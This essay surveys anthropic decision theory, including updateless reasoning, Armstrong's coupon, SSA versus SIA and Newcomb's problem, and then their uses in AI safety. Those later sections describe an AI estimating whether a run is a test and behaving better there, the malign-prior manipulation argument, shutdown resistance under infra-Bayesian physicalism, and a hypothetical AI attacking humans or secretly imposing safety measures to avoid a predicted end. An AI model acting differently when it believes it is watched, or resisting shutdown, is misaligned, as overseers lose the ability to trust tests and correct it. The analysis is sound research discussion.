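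The aim is to stop an agent's plans from conflicting over time. *Updateless Decision Theory*, an introduction to the subject, compares the problem to human impatience. People would rather have $200 in a year and a week than $100 in a year, but they lose that preference when both dates are close. Wyeth (2025), in *Pitfalls of Building UDT Agents*, describes a perfect predictor that tosses a coin. On tails, it offers the agent $10. On heads, it pays the agent $1,000, but only if the agent would have refused the $10 on tails. Before the toss, a policy of refusing is worth $500 on average and a policy of accepting is worth $5. An agent that updates on seeing tails will take the $10, whereas a UDT agent will refuse it even though it can no longer win the $1,000.

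An agent that will only gather observations can easily choose a policy in advance by writing down a response to each possible observation. Real agents also learn mathematics, so the later agent is more capable than the one that made the plan. According to Wyeth's *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* (2025), the researcher Scott Garrabrant sees this as closely analogous to AI alignment. The past self, like a human designer, has to hand control to a more powerful agent that it doesn't fully understand.

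### Armstrong's coupon

*Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2017) develops anthropic decision theory (ADT), a version of UDT for anthropic problems, and applies it to Sleeping Beauty. Each time she wakes, someone offers her a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. What is the most she should pay for it?

Beauty can work this out on Sunday, using only the fairness of the coin. Let the price be x. On heads she will buy once and lose x. On tails she will buy twice and gain 1 − x each time. If she adds up her gains across wakings, her expected gain is

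½ × (−x) + ½ × 2(1 − x) = 1 − 3x/2

so she should buy at any price below £2/3, as a thirder would. If she averages her gains across wakings, it is

½ × (−x) + ½ × (1 − x) = ½ − x

and she should stop at £1/2, like a halfer. The two Beauties agree about the coin and differ only in what they want.

To show that Beauty should still follow this plan when she wakes, Armstrong uses three principles:

- *Anthropic diachronic consistency:* agents can commit themselves to a future decision, unless they will forget the commitment or come to want something else.
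- *Irrelevant outside details:* identical agents who face the same choices, consequences and probabilities decide in the same way, however their situation came about.
- *Irrelevant inside details:* agents decide in the same way in two situations if the same joint decisions are possible in both and each gives every agent the same utility.

Consistency over time is enough for the ordinary Sleeping Beauty problem. The principle about outside details extends the result to a version with no Sunday, in which a machine creates one person on heads and two on tails. Selfish agents also need the principle about inside details, because each copy wants the gains for itself. This last principle is the most disputable. A supporter of causal decision theory (CDT) could object that it assumes evidential decision theory's (EDT's) claim that agents should take account of linked decisions they do not cause.

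Armstrong distinguishes five kinds of agent:

| What the agent cares about | Highest price |
|---|---|
| A cause unrelated to anyone's welfare, such as making paperclips | £2/3 |
| Total welfare, including that of copies | £2/3 |
| The average welfare of the copies | £1/2 |
| Itself, defined by physical continuity | £2/3 |
| Itself, defined by psychological continuity | £1/2 |

The difference between the two selfish agents is easiest to see if we name the possible people. On tails the machine creates two identical people, Sleeping Beauty and Snow White, and on heads it creates one of them at random. A physically selfish Beauty does not care what happens if only Snow White exists, so she ignores half of the possible losses on heads and pays up to £2/3. A psychologically selfish Beauty treats Snow White's loss as her own, because Snow White would have the same mind, so she pays at most £1/2.

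An averaging agent must also decide whose welfare to average. If Beauty includes a large outside population as well as her own wakings, her price rises from £1/2 towards £2/3. SSA's probability of heads likewise moves from one half towards one third as the reference class grows. Armstrong therefore links the reference class to the set of people one cares about. This gives the reference class a meaning but doesn't settle whom an averaging agent should include.

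### Agents who are not exact copies

The three principles apply only to identical agents. For agents that aren't identical, ADT uses what Armstrong calls a self-confirming linking. A linking is a restriction on the joint decisions that two agents could reach. It is self-confirming if it comes true whenever both agents believe it. For example, identical agents who believe they will decide alike will do so. The belief that they will decide differently is not self-confirming, because they will reason identically from it and still decide alike. An ADT agent accepts a self-confirming linking with any agent that would do the same, and then maximises expected utility using the ordinary probabilities of the worlds.

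Suppose each copy has a 50% chance of liking the coupon's colour enough to value it at 5p more. At prices below £2/3, copies want to buy whether or not they like the colour, and at prices more than 5p above £2/3, none do. At those prices, copies that assume they will decide alike therefore do so. At prices between the two, the assumption can fail, because if both copies relied on it, only those who liked the colour would buy.

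Agents with different interests may also prefer different linkings, and ADT has no method for dividing the gains between them. Armstrong sets aside this bargaining problem and recommends ADT for its practical benefits, without claiming it is the ideal decision theory.

### The philosopher and doomsday as bets

Armstrong applies ADT to the Presumptuous Philosopher by supposing that the smaller universe contains one such philosopher and the larger a trillion trillion. A philosopher who wants to maximize everyone's total winnings should accept odds of a trillion trillion to one on the larger universe, because if it is real, all the copies win the same bet. Accepting those odds no longer requires any strange confidence about physics. A selfish philosopher bets at even odds, and the paradox disappears.

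That last claim holds only for psychological selfishness. Armstrong himself classifies physically selfish agents as behaving as if they accepted SIA. Philosophers who don't care about universes in which they never exist will therefore also accept the enormous odds, and they can't explain this by citing other people's winnings.

The doomsday argument can be restated as a choice between two coupons. Suppose there is a 50% chance of an event that would save humanity and raise the total number of people who ever live from 200 billion to 200 trillion. One coupon pays £1 if this event happens, and the other pays £1 if an unrelated fair coin lands heads. An agent who cares about average welfare values the coin coupon about 500 times as highly, because it might pay out in the smaller population, where £1 raises the average much more. The agent chooses as if it expected doom, even though it still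 gives survival a 50% chance. An agent who cares about total welfare is indifferent between the coupons.

Armstrong concludes that there is no reason to fear extinction more than the ordinary evidence suggests. The example shows that someone could bet as if the doomsday argument were correct without believing its conclusion. But it doesn't refute the argument, because ADT starts from the 50% figure, and a supporter of SSA would say the agent should have revised that figure.

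ADT can also handle some infinite populations in which SSA and SIA fail. Armstrong says it works as usual if utilities have an upper limit or there are only finitely many options. The limit on utility seems to matter more, because an agent who adds up gains over infinitely many copies gets an infinite total from any winning bet and cannot tell which of two such bets is better.

### Why beliefs and decision theories come in pairs

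Suppose Beauty does assign a probability to heads when she wakes, and wants the highest total gain. Her price then also depends on her decision theory. Under CDT, she counts only the result of her current purchase. Under EDT, she takes into account that if she buys now, she also buys at her other waking.

| Beauty's view | Expected gain from buying at price x | Highest price |
|---|---|---|
| Thirder with CDT | ⅔(1 − x) − ⅓x | £2/3 |
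| Halfer with EDT | ½ × 2(1 − x) − ½x | £2/3 |
| Halfer with CDT | ½(1 − x) − ½x | £1/2 |
| Thirder with EDT | ⅔ × 2(1 − x) − ⅓x | £4/5 |

A thirder with EDT counts the extra waking twice, once in the probability of tails and again in the stakes. She buys at £0.75, although by Sunday's calculation this policy loses £0.125 on average. A halfer with CDT does not count the extra waking at all, so she refuses to buy at £0.60, where buying would gain her £0.10 on average. A thirder with CDT and a halfer with EDT both follow the plan that looks best on Sunday. Both will pay up to the same price, so we can't tell from Beauty's bets whether she is a halfer or a thirder.

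This weakens a common Dutch book argument against halfers. A Dutch book is a set of bets that someone accepts one at a time but that together guarantee a loss. *Sleeping Kelly* (Abramowitz, 2025) describes one devised by the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock. On Sunday, Beauty makes an even bet of £15 on tails. At each waking, she makes an even bet of £10 on heads. If the coin lands heads, she loses £15 and wins £10, a net loss of £5. If it lands tails, she wins £15 and loses £10 twice, which is also a net loss of £5.

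A halfer with EDT avoids the trap because she knows that on tails she would lose the waking bet twice. A thirder with EDT falls into a different trap. If she bets £0.625 on heads at even odds on Sunday and buys the tails coupon for £0.75 at each waking, she loses £0.125 however the coin lands.

Abramowitz objects to Hitchcock's argument for another reason, which is that a sensible gambler considers how much of their wealth is at stake. If Beauty wants her wealth to grow as fast as possible over many repetitions of the experiment, she should bet a third of it on tails at each waking when offered even odds. She gets this answer whether she reasons on Sunday or as a thirder on waking. Abramowitz proves that a thirder who accepts only bets that favour growth is safe from Dutch books, but a halfer who follows the same rule is not.

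However, the proof has Beauty judge each waking bet by itself, as she would under CDT. Let h and t be the fractions of her wealth that she gains on heads and on tails, with losses as negative numbers. A halfer who remembers that she will bet twice on tails accepts if

(1 + h)(1 + t)² > 1

This is exactly the thirder's condition in the proof, so that halfer is equally safe.

### Beliefs that make CDT follow the best plan

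Self-locating beliefs can also change what CDT recommends in Newcomb's problem. A predictor offers an agent an open box containing $1,000 and a closed box. It has put $1 million in the closed box only if it predicted that the agent would take that box alone. Under CDT, the agent normally takes both, because the choice can't change what is already inside. Suppose, however, that the predictor works by simulating the agent, and the agent thinks there is a 50% chance of being the simulation. Taking only the closed box then has an expected value $499,500 higher than taking both, because if the agent is the simulation, its choice causes the predictor to fill the box.

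Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, investigate how far this approach extends. Earlier work had shown that if an agent's choice is linked only to those of exact copies, CDT combined with a generalised form of thirding permits the best advance policy. Cooper and colleagues consider looser links. In one example, a woman cooperates with probability p, and her twin, who must choose twice, cooperates each time with probability

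F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³

This would happen if, for each choice, the twin ran three simulations of the woman, then did what most of them did with probability 5/6 and the opposite with probability 1/6. There would be six simulations and one real woman, so she should give herself a 1/7 chance of being real.

They prove that an exact model of this kind is possible when the link is a suitable polynomial. If the link is merely continuous, simulation models can approximate it, and their best policies converge on best policies for the original problem. If it is differentiable, some self-locating beliefs make CDT permit every best advance policy, and one can assign these beliefs without imagining any simulations. If the link has sudden jumps, in some cases no reasonable self-locating beliefs work. Even the positive results show only that CDT *permits* the best policy, and it may permit worse ones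 too.

It is also unclear whether an agent should hold these beliefs. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, accepts the simulation argument for a nearly perfect predictor, which Neal thinks would have to simulate a person's thoughts. But a predictor that used statistical patterns in, say, age and school grades could be accurate enough for EDT to recommend one box, and Neal would then take both. Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent might identify with anything that behaves exactly as it does, simulated or not. This is hard to accept for a crude statistical predictor, which contains no one the agent could be, and the belief then seems to have been chosen because it leads to the desired act.

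### Whether the disagreement goes away

Carlsmith recommends updateless reasoning to people worried about inconsistent plans, but doesn't think it replaces beliefs. Someone who is selfish or uses CDT can still ask whether the doomsday argument is sound, and hearing that the answer wouldn't matter to an altruist with a different decision theory doesn't answer their question. SSA and SIA also disagree about how large the universe is and how long humanity will last. These are ordinary questions about the world, so they have right answers even if purely self-locating questions don't, as Adlam might argue.

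Selfish preferences are also a problem for the updateless approach. In the discussion of *The Anthropic Trilemma*, Dai imagines someone who will be tortured in an hour, and asks whether this person should make many copies who will escape, to be less likely to experience the torture. Applying UDT here requires translating the fear of a future experience into preferences about whole worlds, and Dai saw no obvious way to do that. Armstrong thinks that selfishness is not a stable concept, and that agents able to redefine it would want to do so. Even if he is right, most people are partly selfish and would want advice that applies to them.

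The psychologically selfish Beauty shows how awkward the translation can be. Before she learns her name, she will pay only £1/2 for the coupon. Learning that she was Sleeping Beauty would rule out the heads world that contains only Snow White. Tails would then be twice as likely as heads, and under CDT she would pay £2/3. The same would happen if she learned that she was Snow White. She therefore knows that she would pay £2/3 after learning either name, but she still won't pay more than £1/2 now.

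Much of the original dispute thus becomes a dispute about values. The halfer position becomes the view that one should average gains across copies, the thirder position becomes the view that one should add them, and the choice of reference class becomes the choice of whose welfare to average. This is progress if people know their values better than their self-locating probabilities, but few people have firm views on how to combine gains across copies of themselves.

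Some philosophers also reject the standard by which updateless agents do better. *On Functional Decision Theory* (Schwarz 2018) considers a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. People who take one box usually end up with far more money, but someone who sees that both boxes are full is certain to get $1,000 more by taking both than by taking one. Schwarz argues that taking both is rational and that the predictor rewards irrational people. The two sides disagree about whether to judge a policy before the agent knows its situation or an act afterwards, and comparing winnings cannot settle that.

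### Updateless agents as a design for AI

UDT appeals to some AI researchers because an agent that uses it has no reason to replace its own decision theory. An agent that updates may want to rewrite itself if it expects to meet accurate predictors, so building an updateless agent from the start might seem simpler.

Wyeth argues that this would be a mistake. An updateless AI with a very broad prior would keep making sacrifices for the sake of universes that its designers already know are not theirs. If the designers in the $10 example know that the coin landed tails, the AI's refusal costs them $10 and cannot benefit them. Wyeth calls such sacrifices a tax and considers them an alignment failure, because no amount of evidence would make the AI stop making them. Designers might accept the tax if they shared the AI's prior almost exactly, but Wyeth doubts that there is one objective prior over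 all possible universes for both to share.

Mistakes in the prior could also become permanent. In *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*, Wyeth warns that an updateless agent might follow a bad strategy forever because it was once wrong about mathematics. Supporters of UDT disagree about how early an agent's commitments should begin, and in the strongest version the commitments begin before the agent exists. Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, adds that updateless agents would probably do worse on average in complex environments, because they could get stuck with bad priors and fail to coordinate with one another.

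Wyeth would have an AI keep updating at least until it knows as much as its designers. Until then, the designers could prevent it from modifying itself or try to design it not to want to. Such an agent would sometimes lose money to a predictor that had examined it earlier. Wyeth thinks humans who reason this way lose almost nothing, because real life contains essentially no problems like Newcomb's. An AI system could lose more, since anyone with a copy of the program can run it in advance to see what it will choose.

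## Where the choice could affect AI safety

### Copies, tests and real use

The choice between SSA and SIA affects an AI's beliefs about its own situation when its hypotheses differ in how many copies of it exist. A company can run the same model thousands of times at once, some in safety tests and some for customers. If an AI knew that 990 of its 1,000 runs were tests but could not tell which kind of run it was in, it would be 99% confident under either rule that it was in a test.

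Now suppose the AI doesn't know how many tests there are. In this invented case, two worlds are equally likely at first. In one, the developers run the AI in 10 tests and 10 real uses. In the other, they run it in 990 tests and 10 real uses. Under SSA, with only these runs in the reference class, the two worlds stay equally likely, so the chance of being in a test is

½ × 10/20 + ½ × 990/1,000 = 74.5%

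The self-indication assumption (SIA) weights each world by its number of runs, 20 in one and 1,000 in the other, so the probability of being in the world with 1,000 runs is 1,000/1,020, or about 98%. An AI that thinks it is probably in a test may behave better than it would in real use, so good test results are weaker evidence of how it will behave once deployed.

A clue can make the rules disagree more. Suppose the AI notices a detail that appears in every real use but in only one test in ten. The first world then has 1 test and 10 real uses with this detail, and the second has 99 tests and 10 real uses. Under SIA, the probability of being in a test is still high, at 100/120, or 83%. Under SSA with the same reference class, it is only 23%, because the detail is also evidence for the first world, where 55% of runs contain it, over the second, where 11% do.

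An AI that used Armstrong's method would not need these probabilities. Suppose that the AI has noticed no clue, and that breaking a rule would bring it a gain in a real use and a loss in a test. The two worlds contain 500 tests and 10 real uses on average, so an AI that adds up results across its runs would break the rule only if the gain were more than 50 times the loss. An AI that averages results within each world would break it only if the gain were more than about 2.9 times the loss. These thresholds match the odds that SIA and SSA give, respectively. An AI that combined SIA with EDT would count the extra tests twice, so its threshold would be about 97 times the loss.

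### The malign prior

Some possible copies of an AI are in other universes. In 2016, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that the universal prior is "malign", meaning that anyone who used it for important predictions could hand control of them to intelligent beings elsewhere. Those beings need not be real in any ordinary sense, because it is enough that some program the prior considers would simulate them. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* sets out the argument roughly as follows:

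1. In the universal prior, each extra bit of length halves a program's weight, however long the program takes to run.
2. A short program can simulate a universe with simple laws in which intelligent life evolves. Xu guesses that 10 to 1,000 bytes would be enough, including instructions for reading out a sequence of data from some place in that universe.
3. Some of the inhabitants realise that their universe is simple, and that what they write in easily described places therefore affects the prior's predictions.
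4. They simulate other universes, find someone who will use the prior to make an important decision, and write out the data that this person's instruments will record. Their program predicts the data correctly, so it keeps its weight while less accurate programs lose theirs.
5. At the important moment, they write something false that serves their own ends.

*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* gives an example of such a decision. People ask the predictor what someone in a sealed room will say after a year of thought, and plan to act on the answer. The inhabitants of the simulated universe could supply a manipulative message instead of an accurate prediction.

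An honest program must contain the laws of physics and a long description of where the instrument is and how it turns light into data. The inhabitants' program can leave out that description because the inhabitants find the instrument themselves.

The fourth step is the anthropic one. The inhabitants consider only sequences that someone will feed into a version of the prior that favours their universe, in order to make an important decision. Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use such a version, and that perhaps one decision in a thousand is important. Ignoring everything else would multiply the inhabitants' weight by a factor of between a billion and a trillion, equivalent to saving 30 to 40 bits of program length. The universal prior can't make the same adjustment for itself, because its definition doesn't refer to anyone using it.

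This step is a selection effect and doesn't depend on choosing SSA or SIA. The choice matters if designers try to fix the problem by having the predictor treat itself as one of the physical predictors that receive its data. As *Some problems with making induction benign* points out, aliens could then build a great many predictors and feed them the same data, followed by a message of their choosing. They could even do this on real planets they control instead of in simulations. If the predictor used a rule that counts copies, it would assign a high probability to the aliens' message coming next. Designers could give more weight to predictors whose decisions have more influence, but they would need to know in advance which parts of the universe matter, and the aliens could exploit any mistake.

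Another objection is that the inhabitants can't observe which part of their universe the program reads, so they don't know where to write. Xu suggests that they could write in many simple places at once. That would take little effort, but the argument works only if they also succeed often enough to outweigh the honest program.

Wyeth used to think that there was no attack, because if sound reasoning implies that we are probably in a simulation, we should believe it and act accordingly. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025) partly withdraws this view. The universal prior does not include the assumption that the predictor is a computer inside the universe, so under this prior, data from a robot's camera are no more natural than data from the inside of a star. The hypothesis that we are not in a simulation therefore needs extra bits to specify that the data reach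 a thinking being. A hypothesis with simulators who care only about decision-makers needs fewer extra bits, because it already implies most of that information.

Wyeth still sees many obstacles to the attack:

- The simulators' universe has to be simple, and intelligent life has to evolve there without special instructions. It also has to appear fairly early, since specifying a very late date could take too many bits.
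- The simulators have to care a great deal about influencing other possible universes and have enough computing power to simulate them.
- They may have to coordinate with simulators in other universes, whom they may not be able to model.
- Our universe has to be computable and preferably simple, and whoever uses the prior here has to be able to work out what the simulators want.

Even if the simulators overcame all of these obstacles, their hypothesis would not start far ahead of its rivals, and it would lose probability each time an important moment passed without interference. Wyeth guesses that the universal prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'", and he is unsure whether the question matters for alignment. No computer can run the full universal prior, so a real AI would use an approximation, which might not have this weakness. That is a good reason not to expect the attack to affect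 present-day systems, but it doesn't show that every approximation would be safe.

### Agents inside the world they reason about

The missing assumption, that a reasoner is part of the world, is central to embedded agency. This is a research agenda of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). AIXI, the standard mathematical model of an ideal AI, combines the universal prior with a fixed boundary between agent and environment that only actions and observations cross. Researchers call the problem of learning without this boundary naturalised induction.

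Vanessa Kosoy, then a research associate at MIRI, described a problem with the boundary in an interview with Filan (2022), *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*. Suppose someone throws a towel over an AI's camera. "All the pixels are black" is a very simple event to the AI, so a hypothesis in which the laws of physics change when this happens is only a few bits longer than one in which they don't. An AI like AIXI would take this possibility seriously, although a physicist would see nothing special about one covered camera. Such an AI also can't make sense of theories about its own origins, because all its hypotheses are about what it will observe.

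*Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Kosoy and Appel, 2021) replaces the observer's point of view with hypotheses about the whole universe and about what programs output. The agent knows its own source code. It locates itself in a hypothetical universe by checking whether that universe runs this code, and on what inputs.

To decide whether a universe runs a program, Kosoy and Appel ask whether the physical world would look different if the program's output were different. Suppose a lamp would have a 90% chance of being on if the output were 1, and a 20% chance if it were 0. The two cases overlap by 30% (20% for "on" and 10% for "off"), so the probability that the universe runs the program is at least 70%. An infra-Bayesian agent may use a set of probability distributions and prepare for the worst of them. It needs to do this because it can't hold a complete description of a universe that contains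 it.

The theory has no separate rules for translating physics into one observer's data, so simulators would gain nothing by making those rules shorter. Kosoy and Appel present this as a way to prevent attacks like Christiano's. However, they proved only the theory's basic mathematical properties, not that an agent using it would learn well.

The theory also implies that the number of identical copies doesn't matter in anthropic reasoning. Kosoy asks Filan to imagine an AI running on two servers in different rooms, then on two servers side by side, and then on one computer that does every calculation twice to catch errors. There is no clear point at which two copies become one, so Kosoy concludes that the number of copies is not well defined. In the example with 20 and 1,000 runs, if every run received the same input, the two worlds would remain equally likely, and the theory would not assign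 a probability to being in a test. If the inputs varied at random, the world with more runs would be more likely to contain the input the AI received. This is close to Neal's full non-indexical conditioning, which also depends only on whether someone with these exact memories exists.

The theory's main drawback is that it restricts the agent's preferences. Under the theory, an agent can establish that a universe runs a program but can never rule this out, because a closer look at the physics might reveal more computation. An agent that prepares for the worst would therefore have to assume that any computation it disliked was already running. Kosoy and Appel conclude that the agent's preferences must never count additional computation as bad, a requirement they call the monotonicity principle.

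For such an agent, the destruction of everything is always the worst outcome. If the agent is selfish, its own death is the worst outcome, and extra copies of it can never make an outcome worse. Kosoy and Appel note that this makes it harder to get a selfish agent to accept being shut down. The principle also conflicts with the common human view that some lives are worse than no life at all. Kosoy and Appel suggest that humans may not reason as perfect physicalists, or that the theory may be wrong. A year after publication, Kosoy still considered this the strongest objection and knew of no way to resolve it without accepting something strange. This is a serious drawback in a theory meant to help with AI safety.

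### Evidential cooperation in large worlds

If the universe is large enough, it contains agents who reason much as we do but want different things. *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs* explains that most of them are so far away that nothing we send could ever reach them. Under EDT, however, a decision to help them is evidence that they will decide to help us. This idea is called evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL). ECL relies only on the similarity between the agents' decisions, whereas in acausal trade agents typically try to simulate each other and make their help conditional on what the other does.

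Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, models the value that an agent can expect as

value from its own actions + (n − 1) × average value provided by each other agent

where n is the number of agents. When n is large, the second part is far more important. But n hardly affects whether a compromise is worthwhile, because distant agents who share one's values will also compromise, so the losses grow with n as well as the gains. What matters is the proportion of agents who want something else. If everyone has the same values, there is nothing to trade. In one version of the model, where returns diminish with the square root of the resources invested, the gains fall roughly with the square of the probability that another agent has different values.

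The anthropic rule can greatly change the stakes. In an invented example, there is a one-in-a-million chance that the universe contains a million civilisations in exactly our situation and a million partners with other values; otherwise, we are alone. Each civilisation like ours loses 1 unit of value by cooperating, and each partner's cooperation is worth 2 units to us. Cooperating therefore produces a net gain of a million units in the large universe but loses 1 unit in the small one.

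| View | Chance of the large universe | Expected gain against expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| EDT with SSA (only civilisations like ours in the reference class) | 1 in a million | 1 against 1 |
| EDT with SIA | 1 in 2 | 500,000 against ½ |
| Updateless, starting from the original prior | 1 in a million | 1 against 1 |

A CDT agent refuses to cooperate under either rule, since its choice doesn't affect the partners. With SIA, though, even 1% confidence in EDT might make cooperation look worthwhile, since 1% of 500,000 is 5,000. The FAQ *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* calls this kind of reasoning the "evidentialist's wager".

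An agent that uses SIA with EDT counts the size of the universe twice, as the thirder with EDT did when it overpaid for Armstrong's coupon. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* argues that this is not a good reason to reject SIA, because the case for a rule about beliefs should not depend on how well it works with a particular decision theory. That is reasonable if self-locating probabilities have right answers, but an AI designer would still have to either avoid combining SIA with EDT or accept the bets that an agent using both would make.

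SIA can also make trade less attractive, because it gives more weight to universes with many agents like oneself, including agents who share one's values. Suppose that either 90% or 10% of a fixed number of agents share our values, with both figures equally likely at first. SIA raises the probability of the 90% figure to nine in ten, which lowers the expected share of agents with other values from 50% to 18%.

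According to the FAQ, updatelessness also strengthens the case for cooperation by making many interactions more symmetrical. Agents who know their own values and circumstances are in different positions, but they may have been in similar positions before learning these things, and updateless agents choose from that earlier standpoint.

For AI safety, the practical question is whether an AI should spend resources on the goals of distant strangers. Treutlein suggests that if the gains from evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) are vast, it matters more that AI systems share humans' considered views about decision theory, but warns that promoting ECL could make other AI risks worse. In *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, DiGiovanni (2025) doubts that ECL should guide humans or early AIs. DiGiovanni suggests that agents' decisions may be correlated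 much more closely with those of agents who share their values than with those of agents who don't. If so, most of the agents whose decisions are linked to ours already share our values, and we would gain little from trading with them.

### An AI that expects doomsday

An AI could also apply the doomsday argument to itself. Suppose it uses SSA with all AIs as its reference class, and the total number of AIs that have ever existed keeps doubling. With the same evenly spread prior as in the human case, it should assign a 50% chance to the series ending within one more doubling. A selfish AI might conclude that humans were about to shut it down and try to attack them first, or it might attack other AIs. A well-meaning AI that counted both humans and AIs might expect human extinction and secretly impose extreme safety measures.

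One estimate of the first danger multiplies eight guesses, each of which assumes that the earlier ones hold:

| Step | Guess |
|---|---|
| Artificial general intelligence arrives within 50 years | 80% |
| The doomsday argument with SSA is valid for AIs | 10% |
| AIs are the right reference class | 50% |
| The AI accepts the argument | 75% |
| The argument predicts an early end | 90% |
| The AI has a strong drive to preserve itself | 40% |
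| The AI decides to act | 50% |
| Nobody stops it, and a catastrophe follows | 20% |

The product is about 0.1%. This figure is only illustrative and could be wrong by orders of magnitude.

The second and third steps don't belong in the calculation, because an AI could act on an invalid argument. The calculation should depend on how likely the AI is to believe the argument, whether or not it is sound. Removing those steps would raise the result to about 2%, but the 75% guess would then be too high, since it assumes that the argument is valid.

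The premise that an AI would decide to act is weaker. The doomsday argument doesn't identify what will end the series, and a different kind of system could simply replace AIs. The suggestion that an AI would destroy its rivals also wrongly assumes that SSA fixes the total, so that fewer rivals would leave more for the survivor. Expecting to live longer because one has prevented other observers from existing is like Adam expecting a deer because he has resolved to have children if none appears.

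An AI would also have ordinary evidence about its prospects, such as its developers' plans, and this could easily outweigh the evidence from its place in the series. An AI that would attack people to preserve itself is dangerous whatever it thinks about doomsday. The doomsday argument adds risk only when it leads such an AI to attack when it otherwise wouldn't, so preventing the drive for self-preservation would do more good than correcting the AI's views on SSA.

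### What language models answer

In early 2026, an informal test called *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder* asked seven leading language models for their "personal answers" to Sleeping Beauty and Newcomb's problem, and their confidence in each. Four were American (ChatGPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 and Grok 4) and three were Chinese (DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-Max). All seven answered one third for Sleeping Beauty and one box for Newcomb's problem.

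The test was small, and the word "personal" may have influenced the answers. Two of the models ran in the tester's own accounts, which might have contained saved preferences, although anonymous attempts gave about the same results. The models' stated confidence varied between attempts. After a series of posts in favour of double halfing and some further discussion, Claude sometimes switched to that view with 55% confidence. Newer models have since replaced those tested.

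Agreement among the models doesn't show that one third is correct, since they may have learned the answer from similar texts. It also doesn't show that they apply a consistent rule. When the tester reduced the $1 million prize in Newcomb's problem to $1,001, DeepSeek and Kimi switched to taking both boxes. DeepSeek and Grok both calculated that taking one box was worth about $990 and taking both was worth about $1,010, but Grok still chose one box.

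A model's answer to the Sleeping Beauty problem also doesn't necessarily determine how it acts. A model that answers "one third" might never use SIA when judging whether it is being tested. Betting questions would be more informative, because the price a model would pay for Armstrong's coupon, for example, could distinguish a thirder who uses EDT from one who follows the plan that looked best on Sunday.
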